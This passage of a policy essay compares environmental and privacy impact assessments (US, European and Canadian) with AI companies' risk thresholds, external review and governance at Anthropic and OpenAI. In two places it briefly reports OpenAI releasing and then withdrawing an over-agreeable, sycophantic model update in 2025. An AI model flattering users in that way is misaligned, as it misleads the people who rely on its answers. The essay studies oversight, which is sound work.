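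They gave several kinds of reasons. Some said the effect would be brief or local, or that the predictive model was uncertain. Others switched to a less strict threshold, or pointed out that conditions were over the limit before the project began. Any of these reasons can be sound. A pollutant that exceeds its limit for an hour beside a fence may hurt nobody. But uncertainty could equally mean the effect will be worse than predicted, and the fact that a river is already too polluted is a poor reason to pollute it further.

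Other specialists objected to the paper. According to Singh, Lerner and colleagues' *Response to critique of “The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment”* (2019), they said it defamed practitioners, aimed to turn assessment into a scientific enterprise and ignored how complex the work is. The critics have a point about complexity, since assessors have to weigh things that no single number captures. Ten assessments from one province are also a small sample. Still, if the assessors had exercised judgment evenly, we would expect them to have found at least one of these effects significant. Clarke Murray and colleagues want governments to make their thresholds legally enforceable.

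In *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), many of the same researchers examined 68 statements from seven jurisdictions: British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The median statement reported two significant effects from the project itself and no significant cumulative effects. Every statement relied on professional judgment for most or all of its decisions about significance, and 69% did not clearly describe the criteria.

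About a fifth of the statements judged significance both before and after mitigation, and these show how much the conclusions depended on mitigation. They listed 447 significant effects for which the developer had proposed mitigation. When assessors took that mitigation into account, they judged 22 of the effects still significant and the other 425, or 95%, insignificant.

Mitigation can be very effective, so the figure alone doesn't prove bias. But no statement documented both how well the measures would work and how uncertain that was. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five of the 425 measures worked. Then 85 effects would still be significant, in addition to the 22 that the assessors admitted, and the true total would be nearly five times the reported one.

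US law gives agencies a particular reason to count on mitigation. If a short assessment points to a significant effect, the agency must write a full statement unless it commits to measures that bring the effect below that level. Lawyers call a finding based on such measures a mitigated finding of no significant impact. It can be good for the environment, since a highway department that moves a road away from a wetland to avoid writing a full statement has still spared the wetland. The finding is less reliable when it rests on a promise of later action, such as creating a new wetland elsewhere, because the new wetland may fail.

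Singh and colleagues also found that some mitigation measures were worded too vaguely to enforce, such as those a developer would take "where feasible". These made up between 5% and 11% of the measures in the typical statement. That share is fairly small, and the permits that follow often add detail, so the untested assumption that the clearly worded measures will work is probably the larger weakness.

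### How many predictions come true?

In the 1980s American researchers examined 29 impact statements from the 1970s, on dams, highways, power plants, public land and housing. They found 1,105 forecasts and compared 239 of the predicted effects with what had happened. They published their audit in 1987. Later audits include the first national audit in Australia, published in 1991, and a British one, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*.

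| Audit | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | 239 predicted effects from 29 statements | 69 accurate or nearly so; 64 within the range of a vague forecast; 15 plainly contradicted; 91 somewhere in between |
| Australia, 1991 | Only important predictions with numbers that someone could test | Average accuracy of 44%, where 100% would be a perfect match |
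| United Kingdom | 865 predictions from 28 projects | 488 could be checked, and 383 of those were accurate or nearly so |

In the British study, the researchers could check only 44% of the predictions, and 79% of those more or less held. They couldn't tell whether the other 377 came true. The Australian figure is lower partly because that audit excluded vague statements and tested only numerical predictions, which are easier to get wrong.

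The Australian audit also found that predictions were on average only 33% accurate when an effect turned out worse than predicted, compared with 53% when it was as bad as predicted or milder.

Few of the American forecasts were flatly wrong. One exception was in a 1977 impact statement for a housing development next to a police firing range in Virginia. The statement ruled out any possibility that bullets would overshoot the range, but in April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and yards in the development.

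On the other hand, the American researchers found only three effects that the statements had failed to anticipate, and two of those were minor and beneficial. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says that assessors rarely miss an effect but often overestimate or underestimate it. For established kinds of project, assessors seem to be better at listing the possible harms than at estimating their size. That is encouraging for anyone drawing up risk categories, but it may not carry over to AI, because people had been building dams and highways for a long time before anyone had to assess them.

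### Why vague forecasts survive

Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 American forecasts contained numbers, and only one included a numerical probability. In 29% of them, assessors wrote only that something "may" or "could" happen, and such a forecast can't turn out wrong. If assessors gave probabilities instead, an auditor could check, for example, whether about 80% of the effects they had called 80% likely actually happened.

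One impact statement, for new apartments in St. Paul, Minnesota, forecast that the school system would have enough room for any children who moved in. The local school then had about 300 pupils and had once had almost 600, so the forecast would have held whether enrollment fell or nearly doubled. An auditor learns almost nothing from its success. But as the researchers pointed out, it was a sensible thing to tell the city, which needed to know whether the school would overflow and had little use for an exact number of pupils. A forecast should be precise enough that the decision would change if it were wrong, and this one arguably was.

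Many others are vague for worse reasons. According to EIANZ, assessors still tend to leave out how uncertain their predictions are, partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge. Predicting that a mine will halve a fish population gives the mine's opponents an argument, which an assessor can avoid by writing that there may be some effect on fish.

Follow-up is rare partly because money and attention are mostly available before approval. The developer has a strong reason to pay for studies then, since the project can't go ahead without them. After approval, a study can only cost the developer money and reveal mistakes. Later auditors often find that nobody collected the data. The American researchers obtained 42 sets of economic figures over time but only nine on plants and animals, which were among the things NEPA was meant to protect. Lincoln Smith (1991), in *Environmental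 impact assessment*, found that scientists usually predict effects on aquatic life without testing their predictions.

Storey's *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* explains that Canada's 1992 assessment act called for follow-up programs to verify predictions and measure whether mitigation worked. In the United States, *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a request from AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, still calls for basic research into when NEPA predictions are likely to be inaccurate.

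Assessors can also avoid being wrong by not looking far enough ahead. Mines can leak acid into streams for decades or centuries after they close. Singh and colleagues looked at nine impact statements for mines with this risk, and only one covered a period anywhere near that long. Most of the others stopped within four years of closure. Their predictions might be accurate for those years and still leave out most of the harm.

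### Fifty losses of one percent

Assessors who study one project at a time can easily miss cumulative effects. Suppose that each new project in a valley destroys 1% of the remaining habitat, and that assessors reasonably consider a loss of 1% insignificant. After fifty projects, the share left is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the valley has lost about 39% of its habitat without a single significant effect. Each assessor can be right about the project at hand, because each compares it with the valley as it was the year before. Comparing it with the valley before the first project would reveal the loss, but it would also make the fiftieth developer answer for the other forty-nine.

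Two projects can together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, fish already weakened by warm water from one project may die from a dose of poison from the other that they would otherwise survive. Such interactions are common in nature, but only 4% of the 68 statements that Singh and colleagues read considered them. Another 15% considered effects that simply add up. The remaining 81% either gave no method for assessing cumulative effects or gave one that didn't mention how effects combine.

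None of the statements proposed additional mitigation for cumulative effects. One likely reason is that a developer can plant trees on its own land but can't make the mine upstream do the same. The Canadian researchers Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig had already argued in 2006 that governments should assess cumulative effects mainly by studying whole regions, rather than leaving the work to documents written to get single projects approved. A government can cap the number of mines in a valley, but to do so it must be willing to refuse a mine that looks harmless on its own.

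### Does any of this help the environment?

Ortolano and Shepard (1995) describe two benefits of assessment. It forces a "hard look" at a project's effects and helps the people affected to coordinate. They also report the objection that this view ignores politics and is unrealistic about how officials make decisions. An agency that has already decided to build a dam is unlikely to change its mind because of its own report.

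Rejection rates are a poor measure of what assessment achieves, because they leave out the plans that developers drop before applying. When Singh and colleagues collected their data, authorities had approved 78% of the projects and rejected only 4%, with the rest still under consideration. These figures seem to support the skeptics, but they could also occur if assessment stopped many plans early. Suppose that developers drop 30 of every 100 plans after a consultant warns them about the likely effects, and authorities then reject 3 of the other 70. The official rejection rate would be about 4%, even though assessment had stopped a third of the plans. Singh and colleagues accept that their low counts of significant effects might likewise mean that the worst projects never get that far. We can't tell from figures like these which explanation is right, and the final statement includes little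 about the changes that developers make before they apply.

There is better evidence on promises. In the American audit, forecasts about mitigation were the most accurate kind, and agencies had generally done what they said they would. This doesn't show that the measures worked, but a promise in a public document does seem to have some effect on what an agency does.

Public scrutiny can also stop a project. In January 1971, a year after NEPA became law, a federal court halted work on a canal across Florida after environmentalists sued. Days later, President Nixon ended construction on the advice of the Council on Environmental Quality. The Irish case also drew on complaints about particular bogs. In both cases, people outside the agency used a rule to challenge a decision they would otherwise have had to accept.

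In the 68 international statements, assessors had consulted business groups for 88% of the projects but community organizations for only 51%. Most consultation meant recording people's concerns or replying to them at a meeting. In five of the seven New Zealand statements, however, teams of Māori participants took part in determining significance by deciding which cultural values were at risk and assessing the effects on them.

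### American law since 2025

In the United States, outsiders now have less power to challenge an assessment because of a case about an 88-mile railroad in Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the line without a hard look at its effects, including those of the oil industry at either end. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Court held that NEPA did not require the board to consider projects separate from the railroad in time or place, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference in such cases.

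The ruling is partly about scoping. A railroad built to carry oil makes more drilling worthwhile, though it is reasonable to say that a railroad board has no authority over drilling or refining and should study what it can control. If the board assesses only the track and the officials who permit wells assess only the wells, the combined effect may not appear in anyone's assessment.

A flawed assessment is also less likely to stop a project. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a law firm's summary, notes that an agency's approval can stay in force while the agency redoes part of its analysis. The Court was responding to a real problem. Agencies afraid of lawsuits had been taking more and more time to write longer and longer statements, and some of that work protected the agency rather than the environment.

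The government also withdrew the common rules for carrying out NEPA. The Council on Environmental Quality had issued them in 1978 under an order from President Carter. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the council concluded that it could not issue rules binding other agencies without the order. It removed the rules through an interim measure in February 2025 and made the removal final on January 8, 2026. It had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made no changes in response.

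NEPA remains in force, and many agencies have updated their own procedures. When the common rules ended, agencies were still bound by their own regulations, many decades old and inconsistent with Congress's 2023 amendments, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

Such categories can be unstable even in public law, as the treatment of cumulative effects shows. The council removed cumulative effects from its definition of effects in 2020, restored them in 2022, and removed the whole definition in 2025. These revisions followed changes of president rather than new evidence about rivers or forests.

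### What carries over to AI

A model's capability is a little like the area of a bog in that it is relatively easy to measure and gives some indication of the possible damage. But much depends on where the model is deployed, as it did with Grok's image editing on X. The Irish ruling suggests that a company could set several thresholds for the same capability, such as a lower one for products aimed at children or for models that anyone can download and modify.

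Environmental assessors could learn from the companies to use a fixed year as a baseline. OpenAI compares with 2021, and Anthropic gives 2023 as an example, whereas assessors tend to judge each project against the environment as it was the year before.

AI companies also rely on mitigation, much as project developers do. The 425 effects that mitigation made insignificant on paper are a reason to ask the companies for evidence that theirs works. They compare fairly well with developers here, because some publish failure rates. OpenAI reported how often its Astra model refused forbidden cyber requests, which is at least some evidence, while none of the 68 environmental statements assessed both the effectiveness of its mitigation and the uncertainty.

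The comparison with environmental assessment is weakest where AI companies most need help. Someone assessing a proposed dam can count the fish before and after it is built, and can learn from thousands of earlier dams. An AI company has no such counts or earlier cases for a catastrophic biological attack or a loss of control. Cyberattacks and users' emotional reliance on chatbots are closer to the environmental case, since they happen often enough to count before and after a release.

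Even with all these advantages, environmental assessors made a large share of their forecasts too vague to check and rarely followed up. This is partly because ecology is difficult, but assessors also chose vague wording, and nobody paid for follow-up. AI companies have the same incentives. When a company describes a risk as "very low", it is making the kind of verbal forecast that auditors could not check, even though the tests behind it may be quantitative. Companies could avoid some of these problems by planning follow-up before a release.

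AI companies can withdraw an update to a hosted model much faster than anyone can remove a dam. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its over-agreeable update within days. A wrong prediction about a hosted model can therefore do much less harm than a wrong prediction about a bog, provided that somebody is watching for the harm. Companies lose this advantage once they let people download a model, because they can't take the copies back.

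## What does privacy impact assessment show about checklists and harm?

Privacy assessors have no direct measure of harm comparable to a fish count. Two people may react very differently to the same leak, and much of what they lose, such as the ability to talk freely to a doctor, can't be measured in units. Governments have therefore relied mostly on written questions about how an organization handles data. The best-known American rules come from the E-Government Act of 2002, and the best-known European ones come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

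### Seven questions about handling data

A US federal agency must write a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys a computer system that handles identifiable information about members of the public. It also needs one before it starts collecting such information electronically from ten or more people. Bolten (2003), in *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act*, a memo from the director of the White House budget office, lists seven things the agency has to describe:

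1. what information it will collect
2. why it is collecting it
3. how it intends to use it
4. with whom it will share it
5. what chances people have to refuse or consent
6. how it will keep the information secure
7. whether it is creating a "system of records", a set of files that falls under the Privacy Act of 1974

All seven are about handling data. The agency must also state which choices it made because of the assessment, and for major systems it must consider the consequences of collecting the information and the alternatives. But even the risk assessment that staff write early in a project consists of threats related to those seven items. The Department of Justice likewise describes an assessment as an analysis of how an agency collects, stores, protects, shares and manages information. For simple, routine databases, an agency may use a checklist or template.

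The rules leave some privacy risks unassessed. An agency needs an assessment if it systematically adds a data broker's records to its own system, but not if its staff only occasionally look people up in the broker's database. Enough separate lookups could reveal as much as a merged database. The memo also defines an "individual" as a US citizen or permanent resident, so agencies don't have to assess systems that hold information only about tourists or asylum seekers.

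### How the European "high risk" trigger works

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when an organization's use of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk to the rights and freedoms" of people. These rights include free speech, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination, as well as privacy. As written, this requirement addresses harm much more directly than the American list does.

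"High risk" is vague, so the regulation gives three examples: automated evaluation that leads to decisions with serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of Europe's privacy regulators, expanded these into nine criteria in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017).

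| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | A company builds marketing profiles from visits to its website |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Software excludes people from a benefit |
| Systematic monitoring | Cameras pick out cars on a highway |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | A hospital keeps medical records |
| Large scale | A project covers much of a country's population |
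| Matching or combining datasets | A firm merges data in a way its customers wouldn't expect |
| Vulnerable people | The data are about children, patients or employees |
| New technology | A building combines fingerprint and face recognition at the door |
| Keeping people from a right, service or contract | A bank uses a credit database to decide who gets a loan |

As a rule of thumb, a project that meets two criteria needs an assessment. Suppose a school of 400 pupils wants a chatbot that tutors them and alerts a counselor when one seems distressed. The pupils count as vulnerable because they are children, records of their distress are highly personal, estimating distress is a kind of scoring, and the technology is new. The project meets four criteria, so the school needs an assessment, even though the project is small and a person decides what to do about each alert.

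The organization counts the criteria before it considers any safeguards. This is stricter than American environmental law, which lets an agency avoid a full study by promising mitigation. The Article 29 Working Party also recommends an assessment whenever it is unclear whether the law requires one. Similarly, under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as dangerous if tests couldn't rule that out.

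The count isn't binding. An organization may decide that one criterion is enough, or that two are not, if it records its reasons. Under the guidelines, a doctor working alone meets two criteria by handling sensitive data about vulnerable people, but probably doesn't need an assessment. A hospital does, because it also handles data on a large scale. The exception is reasonable for each doctor, but a thousand doctors with 2,000 patients each hold the records of two million people, possibly all in the same software, and none of them would have to assess it. As a partial remedy, the guidelines suggest that the maker of a product assess it once and share the results with the organizations that use it.

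An organization that is required to do an assessment must describe its plans, judge whether they are necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and say how it will address those risks. If the remaining risk is high, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. An organization that skips a required assessment or does it incorrectly can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

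### What people lose

The legal scholar Daniel Solove's influential taxonomy of privacy, from the 2000s, sorts problems mainly by what someone does: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, or intruding on a person's life. The official forms follow a similar logic. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) instead sorts harms by what people lose. It treats "problem" as a broader idea than harm, which it defines as something that leaves a person or society worse off.

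Their typology has seven kinds of harm. The table sets each beside the nearest item on the American list.

| Kind of harm | Example | Nearest item on the American list |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | An attacker finds a victim's home address | Sharing and security |
| Economic | A thief uses stolen data to commit fraud | Security |
| Reputational | A credit report wrongly marks someone as a terrorist | None; accuracy is not on the list |
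| Psychological | Someone lives with anxiety after a leak | None |
| Autonomy | A company manipulates people, or they stop speaking freely | Consent, which covers part of it |
| Discrimination | An employer uses health data to deny a promotion | Intended use, if the agency foresees it |
| Relationship | People stop confiding in those they relied on | None |

This comparison is a little unfair to the American form, since a good assessor can discuss any of these harms under "risks and effects". Other laws cover some of what the list leaves out. But the form doesn't prompt a hurried assessor to consider these harms.

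Citron and Solove wrote mainly for American courts, which often dismiss privacy cases because the plaintiff can't prove a financial or physical injury. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) objects that both of the scholars' lists derive from US case law, while research on people's experiences finds that people often feel privacy harms quite differently. So the typology is an imperfect standard for judging the forms, though it is much broader than they are.

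There is a good argument for asking about data rather than harm. The harm from a disclosure depends on what the recipient does with the data, perhaps years later, and the recipient may not know yet. An agency can't predict this, but if it doesn't collect someone's birth date, it has no copy that can later be misused. How an agency handles data is therefore a proxy for many harms at once. This proxy works best for harm from leaks or careless sharing, and worst for harm from a system that does exactly what its owner intended.

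### Harms with no box

People may change their behavior because of what they think an organization knows. After news that the gay dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, some users said they would no longer give that information to any dating app. They would lose a way to tell partners their status, but an assessor who looked only at the data might count the change as an improvement because the apps would hold less sensitive information.

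Such a chilling effect doesn't require any misuse of data. Calo (2011), in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, argued that privacy harms and privacy violations can each occur without the other. An employee who wrongly believes that the boss reads private messages may stop writing them. Conversely, someone who secretly reads such messages and does nothing with them has violated the employee's privacy, perhaps without any further consequence. A form that checks whether an organization follows its rules on data will miss the harm in the first case.

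The loss of trust can spread in the same way. Citron and Solove give the example of fertility apps, where women discuss miscarriages and infertility with strangers who become friends. If the company leaks those conversations, its security review may record how many accounts the breach affected. That number doesn't include the friendships that end or the women who decide never to join such a group.

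The people harmed may not be in the database. Someone who takes a genetic test reveals a good deal about a brother who never agreed to one. A city that plans its bus routes from phone location data may close a stop used mainly by old people without smartphones, who lose their bus even though the city holds no data about them. The GDPR leaves a little room for such cases, because its test for whether an assessment is required refers to people in general. But the assessment's required section on risk covers only "data subjects", the people the data describe, and the regulation mentions "other persons concerned" only in the section on safeguards.

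Small harms add up in privacy too, as when a hundred companies each send the same person unwanted email. Regulators can act on small harms to many people, but they don't have the staff to do it often. Citron and Solove report that in one year Americans made 47,704 complaints under the law on telemarketing calls and faxes, and the responsible agency issued 23 citations, about one for every 2,000 complaints.

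### Two agencies and one kind of chip

*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) is the best-known comparison of how agencies use these assessments. It covers two programs that put radio-readable chips in travel documents. The State Department wanted the chips in US passports, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted them in the forms that foreign visitors carry.

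The State Department's assessment was about a page and a half long and didn't mention the radio technology or any risk from it. Staff had discussed "skimming", or reading a chip without its owner's knowledge, as early as January 2003, but the department didn't order tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, months after finishing the assessment. That same month, it published a proposal to leave the data unencrypted because it was already printed inside the passport. This reasoning didn't account for the difference between showing a passport to an official and broadcasting its contents to anyone nearby with a reader, who could use them to pick out an American in a crowd.

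After criticism, the department added encryption, a locking code and shielding in the cover, and the passport came out a year late. The department never reconsidered whether the passport needed a radio chip.

Homeland Security wrote two assessments, one of eight pages and one of 33, that mapped the flow of data and paired each threat with a countermeasure. Its privacy officer met with privacy and immigration groups, and the department took up their concerns in later assessments and in the design. The chip held only a number that linked to a database, so anyone skimming it would have learned much less.

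Bamberger and Mulligan trace the difference to three things. Homeland Security's privacy chief, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the secretary and could take problems to Congress. She had hired privacy specialists with varied backgrounds and placed some of them inside the units that ran the programs. She had also persuaded the secretary to set up a committee of outside experts, and officials had to explain their plans to it. At the State Department, the senior official for privacy had many other duties, and the post was vacant for more than a year after May 2005.

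The law explains even less of the difference between the two agencies' assessments than the comparison suggests. Bamberger and Mulligan describe the agencies as facing an identical mandate, but they add in a footnote that agencies could choose whether to assess systems about foreigners. The careful assessment covered such a system, so the department could have skipped it.

Two cases can't show which of the three explanations matters most, especially since all three depended on Kelly, whom the researchers interviewed for the study. Some evidence suggests that the contrast extended beyond these two programs. The Center for Democracy & Technology told the Senate that most State Department assessments ran to one or two pages, compared with 25 to 35 at Homeland Security (CDT, 2008). Length is a crude measure of quality, but an assessor can't analyze much in a page.

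Counting assessments would have given almost the opposite picture. In the government's figures for 2006, the State Department reported complete assessments for 151% of the systems that needed one, an impossible result caused by a difference in terminology. The department looked excellent because it had plenty of assessments, but they were thin. Homeland Security did outstanding work on a prominent program but had no compliant assessment for 76% of its systems, among the worst results that Bamberger and Mulligan cite.

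*Modernizing Privacy Risk Assessment*, a reply in Issues to a 2021 magazine article, complains that many agencies still write one-page assessments with no analysis of risks or harms, although some do more than the law requires. This is one specialist's opinion and isn't based on a count of assessments.

### Assessments as a paper trail

In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) studied how companies put privacy law into practice, drawing on interviews with engineers, privacy staff, lawyers and software vendors, as well as product demonstrations and industry training material. Waldman concluded that many companies use assessments, checklists and policies mainly to show that they have complied. One former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

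Waldman also found that the meaning of "risk" shifts. The lawyers Waldman interviewed knew that the GDPR is about risks to people, but several said that company programs tend to concentrate on the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Suppose a practice causes each of two million users $5 worth of trouble, and the company thinks it has a 5% chance of a $20 million fine. The harm to users totals $10 million, but the company's expected fine is only $1 million.

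Cost to users: 2,000,000 × $5 = $10 million

Expected cost to the company: 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

A $3 million safeguard that ends the practice is well worth it for the users but not for the company. An assessor who considers only the company's risk will advise against it, and may make no mistake in the calculations.

The clearest case in the article rests on a public document rather than anyone's memory. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Google to have an outside assessor check its privacy program. The 2012 report, which is public in redacted form, found that Google's controls worked well enough. According to Waldman, the report based this finding on Google's own description of the program. The FTC had asked for an assessment rather than an audit, so the assessor could rely on what managers said.

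The interviews are weaker evidence because there were few of them, some of the interviewees were former employees, and Waldman met others at privacy conferences. They show that box-checking happens at large companies, but not how common it is or whether users of those companies suffered more harm than others. Waldman accepts that many companies take these procedures seriously, and that the fear of a large fine can persuade executives to listen to their privacy staff. In a later interview with Solove, Waldman said more bluntly that technology companies are "really good at neutering process into check-box compliance".

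### Canada's score

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the Canadian Treasury Board's scored questionnaire for automated decision systems. It consists mostly of multiple-choice questions about the project, the data, the algorithm and the decision. It is better than the American form in that some of its questions are about harm itself, including likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests.

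A system's raw score is the share of possible risk points it gets. Officials also get points for safeguards, and if they get at least 80% of those available, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. A final score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

Consider a system with a raw score of 55%, which is Level III. With enough safeguards, its score becomes

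0.85 × 55% ≈ 47%

and it drops to Level II. Under the rules Canada adopted in 2019, a person had to make the final decision at Level III, while at Level II the software could make it alone. So a department could remove the human decision-maker by adding other safeguards. This may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but officials get many of the points for having a process, such as a documented test for bias, whatever the test finds.

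Adding up points also hides the worst answers. A system that could seriously damage people's health might still get a low total if its data and algorithm are simple. Placing every system with a "very high" answer on harm at Level III or above would prevent this, but it would also give officials a stronger reason to avoid that answer.

The scoring does have advantages. Two departments with similar systems should get similar results, and a minister can see at a glance which projects need attention. Departments also have to publish their results, so an outsider can dispute a particular answer. The GDPR doesn't require organizations to publish their assessments, although the Article 29 Working Party suggested that publishing a summary could build trust. Because publication is optional, it is hard for researchers to draw a fair sample of European assessments, and much of what the public knows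 about them comes from disputes.

### What changes when somebody checks

In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, which scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. The police had written an impact assessment, but the court found it deficient because it was written on the assumption that the scanning did not infringe people's right to private life. Questions about storage would have raised little concern, because the police almost immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match, even though the scanning itself intruded on their privacy.

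The second case involved My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. In October 2023 Britain's privacy regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the chatbot's risks before launching it. The regulator emphasized that the technology was new and that many users were aged 13 to 17, both of which are among the nine European criteria. This scrutiny led Snap to carry out a more thorough review, but by then the chatbot had been available to teenagers for months. The regulator closed the case in 2024 without a fine.

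An early assessment can do more, because designs are still easy to change. Homeland Security developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing the privacy risks, and congressional auditors warned in 2007 that adding controls later could be expensive. That same year, the department abandoned its radio-chip plan for visitors because the system couldn't tell whether the person leaving was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy assessments and the scrutiny that followed did much to bring about that decision. That is plausible, but the chips had also failed reliability tests, so the department might have dropped the plan anyway.

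A required form can also help employees who are worried. A privacy officer who asks an engineer to delay a launch is easily treated as a nuisance, but the engineer's manager must take the request seriously if the officer can cite a legal duty. Kelly used the duty to report to Congress in this way. European organizations must ask their data protection officer for advice and should record it in the assessment, so there is evidence if a manager ignores a warning. If OpenAI had been required to record testers' doubts and a manager's written answer, the launch of its sycophantic model in 2025 might have been slowed, though the form would not have measured the harm.

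This benefit depends on who holds the job. The law requiring assessments did not change after Kelly left, but the post was vacant for ten months, and the next privacy chief had much less experience with privacy policy and weaker ties to privacy experts outside government. A new secretary also moved some authority over privacy to a central policy office.

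## Who decides whether a threshold has been met, and who can object?

A privacy officer can slow a project down, but a new boss can take that authority away. Metcalf and colleagues therefore look for accountability outside the organization, in a forum that can order changes or remedies. Without one, a company decides for itself which impacts to address, as Facebook did after its Myanmar assessment. As supporters of these assessments point out, the public can also act as a forum by boycotting or shaming the company, but only over what it hears about.

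An outsider might object to a company's risk categories because a threshold is in the wrong place or a harm has no threshold at all. An outsider can also dispute the company's finding that a model is below a threshold, or object to its paperwork, for instance because it published a required report late. Most of the checks that existed in late 2026 concerned findings or paperwork.

### When the rule comes from the company

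Even a real forum may end up judging an organization by the organization's own standard. Edelman and Talesh call this "legal endogeneity". It starts with a law so vague that nobody knows exactly what it demands. Organizations respond with something visible, such as a written policy or a complaints office. Lawyers and consultants recommend the same arrangements to other clients until they become standard practice. Regulators and judges, who must also interpret the law, come to accept these arrangements as evidence of compliance, often without asking how well they work.

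Much of Edelman's evidence came from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination but contains little about how employers should prevent it. Many employers set up internal grievance procedures, which the act did not require. In 1998 the Supreme Court made such procedures part of an employer's defense against some harassment claims.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them set their own thresholds. A developer that sets a high threshold and keeps to it has complied. The case for this approach is that it lets the state enforce what was a voluntary promise, and that legislators would have struggled to write a better threshold themselves. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026 and still found it hard to apply.

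In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) accepts much of this diagnosis but is more hopeful. Only the developer has the expertise and information needed for an assessment, so it will always have some discretion, and regulators need its cooperation. The profit motive and the fear of lawsuits will make it hard, at least at first, to get companies to consider social effects early. But assessments leave records that policymakers can learn from, even when companies don't fully comply. Selbst expects that the practice could also help change the industry's culture over time.

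Some evidence supports the point about records. Outsiders could dispute Anthropic's May 2026 change to its biological threshold because the company keeps a public changelog. SB 53 also requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so a future investigator could read what was withheld from the public. But learning from records takes time and would come too late for a harm that happens only once.

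### Who signs at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Staff specialists, who draft a Risk Report | Staff, whose findings go to an internal Safety Advisory Group |
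| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, on the group's advice |
| Who can change a threshold | The same two people propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same leadership, on the group's recommendation |
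| What a board or trust can do | The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |

Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. The trust and the board normally receive a Risk Report after the two executives have approved it. The trust and the board must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies already create. This exception is sensible because every company in a race can make that argument at the same time.

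OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules have different weak points. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but the framework doesn't require a board vote to change a threshold. Anthropic's board must approve a new threshold, but the policy gives it no vote on ordinary findings about whether a threshold has been met. The board can still replace the chief executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which matters a good deal when a threshold depends on words like "plausible".

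Employees are a further check. When METR reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report, it found that Anthropic's conclusion about its models' research ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of its autonomy tests had saturated. Staff may well be the best judges available, but they work for the company whose plans depend on the answer, and often own part of it. Anthropic lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the full Risk Report. Now at least 200 can, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The change protects secrets as the company grows, but it also means fewer people can check the full report for mistakes.

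### Anthropic's duty to let outsiders in

Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report both covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves so much out of its public version that a reader can't tell whether to agree. The first condition is circular, because if Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, it would not have to hire the reviewer who might correct the mistake.

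Anthropic has gone further than this minimum. METR reviewed the sections on automated research in both the February and August reports, although Anthropic had not concluded that any model had crossed the threshold. In November the company found that it had met the threshold. That should make review less optional, because its plan for that threshold includes outside review of its Risk Reports. The next report is due by February 2027.

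An organization that reviews Anthropic's report can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people doing the work can't have relatives, partners or housemates there. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and may require this later.

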